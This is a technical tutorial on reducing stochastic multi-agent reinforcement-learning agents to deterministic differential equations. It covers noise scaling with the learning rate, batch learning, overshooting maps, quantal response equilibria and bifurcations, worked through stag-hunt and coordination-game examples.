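# Reducing stochastic reinforcement-learning agents to deterministic differential equations: assumptions, fixed points and when the approximation holds

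## The learning agents and the equation that replaces them

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It tries its options, receives a reward for each try, and comes to choose more often the options that have brought high rewards. The agent may be a computer program or a simplified model of a person or an animal. Q-learning, a classic method, stores a running estimate of the reward each option brings, called the option's value or Q-value. Neuroscientists use much the same arithmetic, because the activity of dopamine neurons follows the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected.

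Reinforcement learning is well understood for a single agent in a fixed environment. It is harder to analyze when many agents learn at once and each agent's reward depends on what the others choose. Together the agents form a random system with thousands of interacting parts, so researchers often replace it with a few deterministic ordinary differential equations that a few lines of code can solve. The equations leave out some of what the agents do, and whether they still describe the agents accurately depends on what they leave out.

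### One agent with two options

Call the options A and B, and their values Q_A and Q_B. In each round the agent chooses one option, receives a reward r, and corrects the value of the option it chose:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap between reward and value that one update closes. The other option's value does not change. If Q_A is 0.5, the agent chooses A and the reward is 1, the gap is 0.5. With α = 0.1, the update closes a tenth of that gap and raises Q_A to 0.55. A second reward of 1 would raise it to 0.595. Each further update of the same option multiplies the weight of earlier rewards by 0.9, so after ten of them a reward has about a third of its original weight.

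The values then have to become choices. The softmax choice rule, also called the Boltzmann or logit rule, sets the probability p of choosing A at

p = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)), where Δ = Q_A − Q_B

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly choices follow the values. At β = 0 the agent chooses each option with equal probability, and at a large β it nearly always takes the better-valued one. For a value difference Δ of 0.5 and β = 3, exp(−βΔ) = exp(−1.5) ≈ 0.22, so p = 1/(1 + 0.22) ≈ 0.82. At a given β, p depends only on the difference, so values of 10.5 and 10 give the same probability as values of 0.5 and 0. Many papers use the temperature T = 1/β instead.

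The two rules affect each other. If Q_B is 0, updating Q_A from 0.5 to 0.55 raises the probability of choosing A from 0.82 to 0.84, so the agent will try A slightly more often and B slightly less. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011) cites experiments in which monkeys playing a competitive game chose in a way consistent with the rule.

### Many agents who reward one another

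Rewards can also come from other learners. *How social feedback processing in the brain shapes collective opinion processes* (Banisch, Gaisbauer and Olbrich, 2020) models people who learn from their peers' approval and disapproval whether to voice an opinion or keep silent. *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (Wang, Hua and Liu, 2026) places agents on a network, where each plays a game with all its neighbours and receives the average payoff. A game here is a table that lists the reward for every combination of choices.

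The stag hunt is a standard example. Two hunters who go after the stag together get 4 each. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 1. Stag is therefore the better choice only if enough others choose it too. An agent that has had a few bad rounds with the stag switches to hares, which lowers the reward of stag hunting for everyone it meets. Each agent is therefore estimating rewards that change as the others learn.

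Such a population is easy to simulate, but the runs are harder to interpret. Barfuss (2024) explains why in *Learning dynamics*, a university course text. The agents need many rounds to learn anything because they discard each experience after using it for an update, and the researcher needs many runs to see past the noise. Rare events are hard to learn from, and chance makes it difficult to find the cause of a striking outcome. Beyond the difficulties Barfuss describes, a batch of runs covers only the settings somebody tried, so it will not give the exact β at which the outcome changes or rule out another lasting outcome that no run reached.

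The average reward in a run can stay constant while the agents' strategies keep changing. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows this with rock-paper-scissors. When learners follow the idealised equations of that game, their probabilities of playing rock, paper and scissors cycle endlessly in a closed loop, but the average reward is zero at every moment. A plot of reward against time is therefore a flat line, which most people would read as convergence.

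Exact analysis doesn't solve the problem either. It would have to follow the values of all the agents jointly, including the correlations between neighbours who have learned from each other. Wang and colleagues call this task generally intractable for large populations. A smaller system is therefore appealing, in the hope that it behaves the same way.

### Four replacements

A differential equation gives the rate at which a quantity changes as a function of its current state. Together with a starting point, it determines all the quantity's later values. For example, a cup of coffee loses heat in proportion to the difference between its temperature and the room's, so its starting temperature determines its temperature at every later minute. A fixed point is a state at which the rate of change is zero, which for the coffee is room temperature.

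Four steps lead from the population of learners to an equation of this kind.

1. Expected rewards take the place of sampled ones. Each value then moves by the average of its possible updates, which is a good substitute only when the learning rate is small.
2. Both values move at the same speed. Real agents update only the option they have just chosen, so the value of a neglected option moves slowly, and this step ignores the delay.
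3. One average agent stands in for the many. Every learner then faces the typical behaviour of the population, and no longer its own particular neighbours.
4. The difference Δ takes the place of the two values. The softmax rule uses nothing else, so one equation can do the work of two.

In symbols, let r_A and r_B be the expected rewards of the two options, given how the others currently choose. The agent chooses A with probability p, and only then does Q_A change. Its average change in one round is therefore αp(r_A − Q_A), and that of Q_B is α(1 − p)(r_B − Q_B). Wang and colleagues derive exactly this form for an agent on a network whose neighbours act like the population average. Dropping the factors p and 1 − p puts both values on the same clock:

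dQ_A/dt = α(r_A − Q_A)

dQ_B/dt = α(r_B − Q_B)

Here one unit of time is one round. Kianercy and Galstyan get to the same place by changing the story slightly. Within each short interval their agent samples its actions, works out the average reward of each, and only at the end of the interval updates the values, so that no option misses its turn. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the reduced equation:

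dΔ/dt = α(r_A − r_B − Δ)

The value difference moves towards the difference in expected rewards at a rate set by α. If r_A − r_B were constant, the gap between the two would shrink exponentially, as in the coffee cup example. With α = 0.1, it would halve about every seven rounds.

The full Q-learning rule also includes a discount factor γ, the weight that each update gives to the estimated value of what comes next. The rule adds the term γ max(Q_A, Q_B) to the reward. When both values update at the same speed, they gain the same amount from this term, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, attribute the absence of γ from the usual equations to the original derivation's unstated assumption that updates are simultaneous.

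What makes the reduced equation more interesting than a cooling cup is that r_A and r_B depend on the choices of the other agents. Take the stag hunt, with A for stag and B for hare, in a population where everyone chooses stag with probability p. Stag hunting then brings 4p + 1·(1 − p) = 1 + 3p on average, and hare hunting brings 3. The difference is 3p − 2. Since the average agent meets agents like itself, p follows from Δ by the softmax rule, and the equation needs no further input:

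dΔ/dt = α(3p − 2 − Δ), with p = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ))

With the starting values used above, Δ = 0.5 and β = 3, agents choose the stag 82% of the time. The reward difference is then 0.45, slightly less than the value difference of 0.5, so Δ shrinks, at first by only 0.005 per round. As Δ shrinks, stag hunting becomes rarer and therefore less rewarding, so Δ falls faster. It settles at a fixed point near Δ = −1.99, where an agent hunts the stag about once in 400 rounds. With β = 10 and the same starting values, Δ instead rises and settles near 1, and nearly all agents hunt the stag. How strictly agents follow their values can therefore determine what the whole population ends up doing, which simulation would also show, but only if someone tried both settings.

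Populations with distinct groups need one average agent per group. Banisch and colleagues model a majority and a minority with two coupled equations, in which each group's value changes at a rate equal to its expected reward minus its current value. Their agents get no reward for silence, so a single value per group serves as Δ. The learning rate does not appear in their equations because they measure time in units of 1/α.

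### The same equation for choice probabilities

Biologists had studied a close relative of this equation long before anyone applied it to learning agents. To see the connection, rewrite it for the probability p. The softmax rule turns a small change in Δ into a change in p that is βp(1 − p) times as large, and solving the rule for Δ gives Δ = (1/β) ln(p/(1 − p)). Putting both into the reduced equation yields

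dp/dt = αβ p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B) − α p(1 − p) ln(p/(1 − p))

The first term is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory. In biology, p is the share of a population that is of type A, and the rewards are fitness (reproductive success). A type's share grows when its fitness is above the population average and shrinks when it is below. For a learner, p is the probability of an action, and the same formula raises that probability when the action's reward is above the agent's current average.

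The second term, the exploration term, has no counterpart in the plain replicator equation. It is negative when p is above one half and positive when p is below, so it pushes p towards one half. It comes from the −Δ in the reduced equation. When both options give the same reward, the value difference decays to zero and agents return to choosing each option equally often. The inverse temperature multiplies only the first term, so it determines which term is larger. In the stag hunt at β = 3, the two are almost equal at the start. With α = 0.1, the replicator term adds 0.0203 to p per round and the exploration term subtracts 0.0224, so p falls slowly at first.

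With more than two options, let x_i be the probability of option i and r_i its expected reward. The form in Kianercy and Galstyan, with time again counted in rounds, is

dx_i/dt = αβ x_i [r_i − Σ_k x_k r_k] − α x_i Σ_k x_k ln(x_i/x_k)

The first sum is the agent's average reward, so each r_k must be weighted by x_k. Goll and colleagues omit that weight in their printed equation. With two options, their bracket for option A would then equal r_A − (r_A + r_B) = −r_B, so A's reward would not affect A's growth. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) include the weights in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, where they use the equation for any number of agents and call it smooth Q-learning.

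The link between learning and evolution goes back to a simpler kind of learner. Cross (1973), in *A Stochastic Learning Model of Economic Behavior*, applied to firms and markets a type of rule that adjusts choice probabilities directly, without storing values. In the version now called Cross learning, a reward between 0 and 1 raises the probability of the action just taken, by more the larger the reward, and lowers all the others in proportion. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, gave conditions under which this sort of learning becomes the replicator equation in continuous time. Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, later simulated two Cross learners with steps a thousandth of the usual size, and the paths coincided with the predicted ones in all three games they tried. Sato and Crutchfield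 (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, turned to learners with stored values. They started from agents that add each reward in full to a slowly decaying memory, assumed that the agents interact many times between changes of behaviour, and obtained replicator equations with an extra term for the decay. In rock-paper-scissors these equations produced stable cycles and chaos. Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts (2003), in *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems*, derived equations of the same kind for Q-learning with the softmax rule, and most later work builds on their version. Cross learning shifts every probability in every round, so its limit needs no assumption of equal speeds. For Q-learning, however, as Garrido-Merchán notes, the equation is exact in the limit only if the agent updates all its values at once, and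 it remains an approximation for agents that update just the option they chose.

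## Replacing random updates by their average

When 82% of a population hunt the stag, a stag hunter receives 4 in most rounds and 1 in the rest, for an average of 3.46. The reduced equation uses this average in every round, although no hunter ever receives that amount. The size of the resulting error depends mainly on the learning rate, and a method from the 1970s explains why the error disappears as the learning rate goes to zero.

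### Drift and noise

Let X_n be the list of all the values in the system after n rounds. It has two entries for a single agent and 2N for N agents. Let F(X) be the expected change when the values are X, leaving out the factor α. Every update then has the form

X_{n+1} = X_n + α[F(X_n) + ξ_{n+1}]

where the noise ξ is the difference between the actual change and the expected one. It comes from the agent's own choice, the choices of the others and any randomness in the rewards. Its mean is zero by construction, and so far nothing is approximate. Take an agent that hunts the stag in every round and currently values it at 0.5. The expected change is 3.45 − 0.5 = 2.95. The noise is +0.55 if the partner hunts the stag too and −2.45 if not, which gives it a standard deviation σ of about 1.16.

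Without ξ, the rule becomes X_{n+1} = X_n + αF(X_n). This is Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation on a computer, applied to

dX/dτ = F(X)

with steps of length α. The new time variable is τ = αn, so 1/α updates make one unit: 10 rounds at α = 0.1 and 100 rounds at α = 0.01. *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (2026) calls this time scale the ODE clock, and treats learning as Euler's method plus a random disturbance. On this clock α drops out of the reduced equation, which becomes dΔ/dτ = r_A − r_B − Δ.

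The noise shrinks as α decreases because the random parts of the updates partly cancel, while the expected changes accumulate. In one unit of τ the agent makes 1/α updates. Each changes the values by αF on average, so together they add about F, whatever α is. Each update also adds noise with standard deviation ασ. If the noise is uncorrelated across updates, the variances add up to (1/α) × α²σ² = ασ², so the total noise has standard deviation √α σ. Reducing it tenfold therefore requires a learning rate a hundred times smaller. The standard deviation is about 0.32σ at α = 0.1 and 0.1σ at α = 0.01.

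### What the theorem promises

Benaïm and Hirsch (1999), in *Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with Constant Step Size Whose Average Is Cooperative*, credit Ljung (1977) with introducing the method and give the basic result for a constant learning rate. Join the points X_0, X_1, X_2 and so on by straight lines to get a random path X(τ), and let x(τ) be the solution of the differential equation from the same starting values. Then for any length of time T and any tolerance δ > 0,

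P( max over 0 ≤ τ ≤ T of |X(τ) − x(τ)| ≥ δ ) → 0 as α → 0

In words, for any fixed stretch of rescaled time and any margin of error, the random path will almost certainly stay within that margin of the differential equation's solution for the whole stretch if the learning rate α is small enough. This result doesn't give the rate at which the error shrinks, but summing the random deviations from the average update gives a typical error of order √α. Euler's method adds a smaller error, of order α.

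Kushner and Yin's textbook *Stochastic Approximation and Recursive Algorithms and Applications* (2003) and Borkar's *Stochastic Approximation* (2008) cover the theory at length. For the learners considered here, its conditions reduce to three.

- The rewards are bounded. Without discounting, each update moves a value part of the way towards a reward, so values that start between the lowest and the highest reward stay there.
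- The expected change is smooth, meaning that nearby values lead to nearby expected changes. The softmax rule satisfies this, because the slope of p as a function of Δ is never more than β/4. A rule that always takes the better-valued option does not, because its choices jump when the two values cross.
- The noise averages out. It need not be independent from round to round. Lamouri, Baudry and Gast (2026), in *The Bias of Nonlinear Two-Time-scale Stochastic Approximation under Constant Step-Sizes*, allow noise that depends on the recent past and on the current values, which suits agents whose own choices determine what they observe.

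Smoothness matters because the equation can magnify an early error. If the expected changes at two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states, an error can grow by a factor of at most e^(LT) over a time T. In the stag hunt, the slope of 3p − 2 − Δ is 3βp(1 − p) − 1, which reaches its maximum of 3β/4 − 1 at p = 1/2. Over one unit of τ, an error can therefore grow by a factor of at most about 3.5 at β = 3 and about 665 at β = 10. Most paths do not stay near p = 1/2 long enough for errors to grow this much, but agents that follow their values more strictly (larger β) still need a smaller learning rate for the same guarantee.

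The theorem holds for a fixed T as α shrinks, so it doesn't cover unlimited time. At a fixed α, an unlikely run of rewards can eventually move the agents from one fixed point to another. The theorem also applies only if F is the true expected change, so for standard Q-learners it supports the equations that keep the factors p and 1 − p, not the reduced equation that drops them. It also doesn't justify replacing many agents with an average one, because X contains each agent's values separately.

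Benaïm and Hirsch give a long-run result for cooperative equations, in which raising one variable never slows the growth of another. The equations for two stag hunters who update both values are cooperative because a hunter's reward from hunting the stag rises with the partner's inclination to hunt it. Under further conditions on the noise, such a system spends nearly all its time close to stable fixed points when α is small. The result does not determine which stable fixed points these are, though this is often what one wants to know in the stag hunt.

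### Constant and shrinking learning rates

An agent can eliminate the noise over time by lowering its learning rate α as it gains experience. If it uses α = 1 for its first reward, 1/2 for the second and 1/n for the nth, its value is the average of all rewards so far, which converges to the expected reward by the law of large numbers. The usual requirement for other schedules is that the learning rates sum to infinity and their squares have a finite sum. The first condition lets ODE time grow without limit, so the agent can move away from any starting value. The second keeps the total variance of the random parts of the updates finite. *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms* (Benaïm, 1999) covers the long-run behaviour of such processes.

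Decreasing the learning rate slows learning. With α = 1/n, the elapsed time in the ODE after n rounds is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is about 7.5 after a thousand rounds and only 14.4 after a million. An agent with a constant α of 0.1 reaches 7.5 in 75 rounds. The slowdown is especially important when the other agents are learning too, because an agent that averages over its whole history reacts less and less to changes in their behavior. A constant learning rate also makes the influence of the starting values fade exponentially. For reasons like these, most models of people and animals keep α constant, although this leaves some permanent noise.

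### How much noise remains

The amount of permanent noise is easy to calculate for an agent that updates a value in every round from rewards with a fixed mean and variance σ². Write the rule as Q_{n+1} = (1 − α)Q_n + αr_n. The new reward is independent of the old value, so the variance V of the value obeys

V_{n+1} = (1 − α)²V_n + α²σ²

In the long run V stops changing. Setting V_{n+1} = V_n gives V(2α − α²) = α²σ², and so

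V = α/(2 − α) × σ²

The standard deviation is about 0.23σ at α = 0.1, the same as for an average of 19 rewards, and about 0.07σ at α = 0.01, the same as for an average of 199 rewards. A constant learning rate therefore amounts to a limited memory. Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the spread about three times smaller and the learning ten times slower.

These fluctuations carry over to behaviour. Near p = 1/2, a small change in Δ changes p by β/4 times as much. With β = 3, σ = 1 and α = 0.1, if only Q_A is noisy, the probability of choosing A fluctuates by about 0.17 around its average, whereas the equation would give a constant probability. At α = 0.01, the fluctuation is about 0.05.

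*Constant-Stepsize Stochastic Approximation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind the network model described earlier) extends this calculation to rules in which the expected change is not linear. It proves that, for a constant α, the distribution of the values approaches a unique steady state at a geometric rate. In that state the typical distance from the fixed point is of order √α, and no smaller. After division by √α, the distribution differs from a normal distribution by at most order √α log(1/α). These results hold for unlimited time, but they need the strong assumption that each averaged step brings any two states closer together. In the reduced stag hunt equation, this requires the slope 3βp(1 − p) − 1 to be negative everywhere, so the proof applies only when β < 4/3. The assumption is false in any game with two stable fixed points.

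The √α rule also depends on how strongly the equation pulls the values back toward the fixed point. Wang and colleagues find that the fluctuations scale differently and are no longer normally distributed in some cases where the pull shrinks faster than the distance to the fixed point. Their theory for these cases rests partly on conjectures supported by simulations. For F(x) = −x³, for example, the fluctuations scale as α^(1/4), which is 0.32 at α = 0.01, compared with 0.1 for √α. Noise should be unusually large at values of β where a fixed point is about to lose its stability, because the pull is weakest there.

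Noise can also shift the average. Wang and colleagues give the example F(x) = −x + ½(1 − cos x), with noise of variance 1. The fixed point is 0 and the spread around it is close to √(α/2), or 0.22 at α = 0.1. The term ½(1 − cos x) is never negative, so it pushes x upwards whichever way x fluctuates. Averaging that term over the spread puts the mean of x at about α/8, or 0.0125. This shift is too small next to 0.22 to see in a single run, but averaging a few thousand runs would reveal it, and averaging more would not remove it. According to Lamouri and colleagues, earlier work had already shown that the mean squared error and the shift are both of order α for general nonlinear rules with a single stable fixed point.

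Lamouri and colleagues study systems in which some quantities are updated at a fast rate α₁ and others at a slow rate α₂. When F is linear, the mean squared error of the slow quantities is of order α₂ + α₁², or about 0.011 when α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.001. They prove that when F is nonlinear, the error can be of order α₁ however small α₂ is. These estimates omit unknown constants, so they are not predictions for a particular model. But the nonlinear result shows that an agent's small learning rate does not guarantee that the equation is accurate for that agent, because noise from faster learners it responds to can affect it.

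### Learning from batches

An agent can also reduce the noise through batch learning, in which it keeps its choice probabilities fixed for K rounds and then updates once using the average rewards. Kianercy and Galstyan assume this within each short interval. Ordinary Q-learning is the case K = 1. A large batch also removes most of the difference in how fast the two values update.

If the agent updates an option's value using the average of a batch of K rewards, that average has variance σ²/K, and the remaining variance in the value is α/(2 − α) × σ²/K. With α = 0.1 and K = 100, the standard deviation is 0.023σ. An agent with α = 0.001 and no batches has almost the same standard deviation, 0.022σ, and takes about as many rounds to learn: an initial error halves in roughly 690 rounds, against 660 with batches. The effect of reward noise therefore depends mainly on the ratio α/K.

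Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, find the same scaling for learners that usually take the better-valued option but sometimes choose at random. The noise term in their equations shrinks as 1/√K and disappears when the batch is infinite. Barfuss lists other justifications for leaving out the noise. An agent may have a perfect model of the game and of the others' current behavior, so it can calculate the averages instead of sampling them. Or it may divide a stake among the options in proportion to its choice probabilities, as an investor does, and get feedback on all of them at once.

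The batch size needed in practice has to be found by experiment. Barfuss (2021), in *Dynamical systems as a level of cognitive analysis of multi-agent learning*, compared random batch learners with their deterministic counterpart in four tests. In two of the tests, one with a single agent and one with two, agents choose between a safe action and a risky one that can make the environment collapse. The other two tests use matching pennies, in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, and the players swap roles from time to time. Each test had 10 random runs per batch size and 100 updates per run.

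| Test | α | β | Rescaled time | K = 50 | K = 500 | Largest K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or risky, one agent | 0.05 | 150 | 5 | does not learn to play safe while the environment is intact | learns it, by a different path | 5,000: almost perfect |
| Safe or risky, two agents | 0.04 | 25 | 4 | looks random while the environment is intact | good | 5,000: very close |
| Matching pennies, settling down | 0.05 | 25 | 5 | does not follow the path | good | 2,500: very close |
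| Matching pennies, cycling | 0.02 | 45 | 2 | not close | not close | 5,000: close |

Goll and colleagues summarise the outcome as good agreement for K between about 1,000 and 10,000, but not for smaller batches. In Barfuss's own account, two of the tests also matched well at 500. The cycling test needed the largest batches because small errors shrink near a fixed point but accumulate on a cycle, making the runs drift apart. Barfuss also measured how fast the components of an update converge, using 100 samples for each batch size. Errors in average rewards shrank as 1/√K, as expected. Errors in the estimates of future value shrank more slowly because the agents had to learn those estimates within the batch.

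These thresholds are specific to the tests, which used learning rates between 0.02 and 0.05. For plain reward noise, a smaller α would allow smaller batches. The runs were also short, since a hundred updates at α = 0.05 cover only 5 units of rescaled time. The comparison therefore checks the agreement that the theorem guarantees over a limited time, not what happens afterwards. Even these short runs need many rounds of interaction. With K = 5,000, a hundred updates take half a million rounds.

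*Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011) points out that few people in behavioural economics experiments would play a game 5,000 times before reconsidering, so small batches probably describe these experiments better. An earlier study, *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning* (2009), found that averaging many noisy runs reproduced the deterministic path, but individual runs did not settle on it. In one game, they kept oscillating around a fixed point that the deterministic learner reached and stayed at.

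### Small steps and large ones

An infinite batch removes the noise, but what is left is not yet a differential equation. It is a map, which takes the agents from one update to the next:

Δ_{n+1} = Δ_n + α(r_A − r_B − Δ_n)

Barfuss's tests compared the random learners with a map of this type, so they do not show how well a differential equation would approximate those learners. The differential equation is the limit of the map as α goes to zero. The two have the same fixed points, since both stop changing when r_A − r_B = Δ, but they can differ in whether the agents ever reach one.

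Suppose the state is a small distance from a fixed point, and let λ be the slope of r_A − r_B − Δ there. With several equations, the eigenvalues of their matrix of partial derivatives replace λ. Under the differential equation, the distance changes as e^(λτ), so the state returns whenever λ is negative. One step of the map multiplies the distance by 1 + αλ. The state returns only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires λ to be negative and α to be smaller than 2/|λ|. With a larger α, each step overshoots the fixed point and ends farther from it than it began.

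This can happen to commuters choosing between two roads. Suppose the reward for taking a road is −4 times the share of commuters who take it, so that r_A − r_B = 4 − 8p. The fixed point is Δ = 0, with half the commuters on each road. The slope there is λ = −2β − 1, which is −21 at β = 10. In the differential equation, any imbalance disappears quickly. In the map with α = 0.1, the factor is 1 − 2.1 = −1.1. If slightly more than half the commuters take road A, it becomes crowded, everyone revises their values in the same direction, and the next imbalance is 10% larger and favors road B. The growth stops when Δ alternates between 0.08 and −0.08, with 69% of commuters on road A at one step and 31% at the next. At α = 0.05, the factor is −0.05 and the imbalance is almost gone after one step.

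At α = 0.1 the alternation begins once β exceeds 9.5, and a smaller α raises this threshold but does not remove it. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022), in *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games*, study a related rule for a large population with two resources. They likewise find that a high enough intensity of choice destabilises the equilibrium, however quickly the agents forget past outcomes. The system can then cycle or, as they prove, become chaotic. Forgetting can prevent the chaos.

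In the stag hunt, the agents cannot overshoot, because the slope is 3βp(1 − p) − 1, which is never below −1, so the factor 1 + αλ is never below 1 − α. Overshooting is a risk in games where each agent does better by doing the opposite of what the others do.

Matching pennies, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, is an example where λ is complex. If both players update the values of both options, λ = −1 ± iβ at the fixed point where they choose each option with equal probability. The real part is negative for every β, so the differential equation predicts an inward spiral. Kianercy and Galstyan show more generally that their continuous equations for two players with two options cannot cycle forever at any positive temperature. The map spirals inwards only if |1 + αλ| < 1, which means α < 2/(1 + β²). At β = 5 the limit is 0.077, so learners with α = 0.1 spiral outwards.

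Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2019), in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, note that the differences between difference equations and differential equations can be significant. A researcher who sees cycles in a simulation but not in the differential equation should therefore try a smaller α before attributing the cycles to noise. Larger batches would not have the same effect, because they leave α, and therefore the factor 1 + αλ, unchanged.

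## Fixed points and their stability

Agents who start the stag hunt with Δ = 0.5 end up hunting hares at β = 3 and stags at β = 10, because the reduced equation has one fixed point at β = 3 and three at β = 10. This equal-rate equation updates both values at the same speed, however often the agents choose each option. With this simplification, algebra is enough to find every fixed point, and a derivative shows whether each one is stable.

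### Where learning stops

The equation is dΔ/dt = α(r_A − r_B − Δ), so Δ stops changing when

Δ = r_A − r_B

The value difference has to equal the difference in expected reward, which itself depends on how often agents with that value difference choose each option. Putting the condition into the softmax rule gives

p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

In the stag hunt at β = 3, agents who hunt the stag once in 400 rounds would earn about 1.99 less from the stag than from the hare. That difference in value leads them to keep hunting the stag once in 400 rounds, so this policy is a fixed point.

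Game theorists call such a state a logit quantal response equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced the concept in 1995 to describe people who usually choose the better option but sometimes choose a worse one, especially when the loss is small. *Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) defines it for any number of agents and options as a state in which each agent applies the softmax rule to its expected rewards, given how the others choose. The definition doesn't involve learning, but Leonardos and Piliouras point out that these equilibria are exactly the fixed points of the learning equations at which every option has positive probability. Learners can therefore reach one without knowing the game or even that there are other players.

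A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no agent can raise its expected reward by changing only its own choices. The stag hunt has three: everyone hunts the stag, everyone hunts the hare, or everyone hunts the stag with probability 2/3, which gives both options an expected reward of 3. Quantal response equilibria approach Nash equilibria as β grows, because even a small difference in reward then makes an agent almost always choose the better option. At β = 10, the fixed points of the stag hunt are at p ≈ 0.99995, p ≈ 0.694 and p ≈ 0, each close to one of the Nash equilibria. At low β, there is only one fixed point, and it is not close to any Nash equilibrium. It is at p = 0.5 for β = 0 and at p ≈ 0.20 for β = 1.

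The equations that keep the factors p and 1 − p have the same fixed points, since αp(r_A − Q_A) is zero only if Q_A = r_A. The stability of these fixed points can differ, because the factors make the two values move at different speeds.

### A coordination game in full

Suppose agents receive 1 for choosing the same option as their partner and 0 otherwise. If everyone chooses A with probability p, then r_A = p and r_B = 1 − p, and the difference is 2p − 1. Under the softmax rule, 2p − 1 equals tanh(βΔ/2), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and has slope 1 at zero. The reduced equation becomes

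dΔ/dt = α(tanh(βΔ/2) − Δ)

The fixed points are the values of Δ where tanh(βΔ/2) = Δ. Zero is always a fixed point, and there half the choices are A. The curve tanh(βΔ/2) has slope β/2 at zero and flattens out on both sides. If β is below 2, the curve is flatter than the line Δ at zero and never meets it again, so zero is the only fixed point. If β is above 2, the curve is steeper than the line at zero but stays between −1 and 1, so it crosses the line once more on each side, giving two more fixed points.

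The slope of the right-hand side, divided by α, is β/2 − 1 at zero and (β/2)(1 − Δ²) − 1 at the other fixed points. Small disturbances die out at fixed points where the slope is negative.

| β | Fixed points (Δ) | Probability of A | Slope at Δ = 0 | Slope at the outer points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | none exist |
| 2.1 | 0, ±0.37 | 0.5, 0.69, 0.31 | +0.05 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 0, ±0.86 | 0.5, 0.93, 0.07 | +0.5 | −0.61 |
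| 5 | 0, ±0.99 | 0.5, 0.99, 0.01 | +1.5 | −0.93 |

At β = 3 and α = 0.1, a slight preference for A in an undecided population doubles about every 14 rounds. Near Δ = 0.86, a deviation from that value halves about every 11 rounds. The population therefore settles on a convention, and only the sign of the initial Δ determines which one.

The change at β = 2 is a pitchfork bifurcation. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of fixed points as a parameter varies, and this type is named for the three-pronged fork that appears when the fixed points are plotted against β. Just above β = 2, the distance between the outer points grows as the square root of β − 2, so they separate very quickly at first. Raising β by 5%, from 2 to 2.1, moves the population from an even split to 69% on one option.

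The fork depends on the perfect symmetry of the game. If matching on A pays 1.1 instead of 1, the reward difference is 2.1p − 1, and the number of fixed points does not change at β = 2. One fixed point moves smoothly towards A as β rises from zero. Two more, one stable and one unstable, appear together at β ≈ 2.29 and p ≈ 0.295, well away from the first. This is a saddle-node bifurcation. The stag hunt has one too, at β ≈ 3.11, where its fixed point with mostly stag hunters appears at p ≈ 0.88. At β = 3 the agents therefore cannot settle into mostly hunting stag, however strongly they favour it at the start.

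### Two coupled differences

Two agents with values of their own need two equations. Let R₁ be agent 1's expected reward difference, which depends on agent 2's probability p₂ of choosing A, and let R₂ be the reverse. In rescaled time,

dΔ₁/dτ = R₁(p₂) − Δ₁

dΔ₂/dτ = R₂(p₁) − Δ₂

A single slope no longer describes how a small disturbance evolves, because a change in Δ₁ also affects Δ₂. The Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives, replaces the slope. Its entry in row i and column j is the effect of a small increase in Δⱼ on the rate of change of Δᵢ. Here its rows are (−1, k₁) and (k₂, −1), where k₁ is βp₂(1 − p₂) times the change in R₁ when agent 2 switches from B to A, and k₂ is the same with the agents exchanged.

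An eigenvector of the Jacobian is a direction in which a disturbance keeps its shape, and its eigenvalue λ is the rate at which the disturbance grows or shrinks, as e^(λτ). The fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part and unstable if any has a positive one. For this Jacobian,

λ = −1 ± √(k₁k₂)

In the coordination game at Δ₁ = Δ₂ = 0, both k₁ and k₂ are β/2, so the eigenvalues are −1 + β/2 and −1 − β/2. The first governs disturbances that move Δ₁ and Δ₂ in the same direction, which grow when β > 2, the same threshold as for the average agent. Disturbances that move them in opposite directions are governed by the second and always die out. In games that reward agents for choosing differently, the opposite disturbances can grow instead. The single equation for an average agent cannot represent these disturbances, so it does not show when a uniform population splits.

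A fixed point changes stability when the real part of an eigenvalue passes through zero as β varies. If the eigenvalue is real, fixed points appear, vanish or exchange stability, as in saddle-node and pitchfork bifurcations. If the eigenvalues are a complex pair, the state spirals around the fixed point, and the spiral turns from inward to outward when their real part becomes positive. This is a Hopf bifurcation, and it often produces a stable limit cycle, a closed loop that nearby paths approach.

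The two-agent system above cannot undergo a Hopf bifurcation, because its eigenvalues are complex only if k₁k₂ is negative, as in matching pennies, and their real part is then −1 at every β.

### All games with two players and two options

Kianercy and Galstyan classified the fixed points for every game of this kind. In the symmetric case, where both agents face the same rewards and choose A with the same probability, the fixed-point condition is

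ap + b = ln(p/(1 − p))

Here b is β times the advantage of A over B when the partner chooses B, and a is β times the change in that advantage when the partner switches to A. The left side is a straight line with slope a. The right side rises from minus to plus infinity, and its slope is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is never less than 4. A line with a slope of 4 or less can therefore cross it only once. A steeper line crosses it three times if b lies between two limits, which are the values of ln(p/(1 − p)) − ap at the two points where the slopes are equal:

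p = ½(1 ± √(1 − 4/a))

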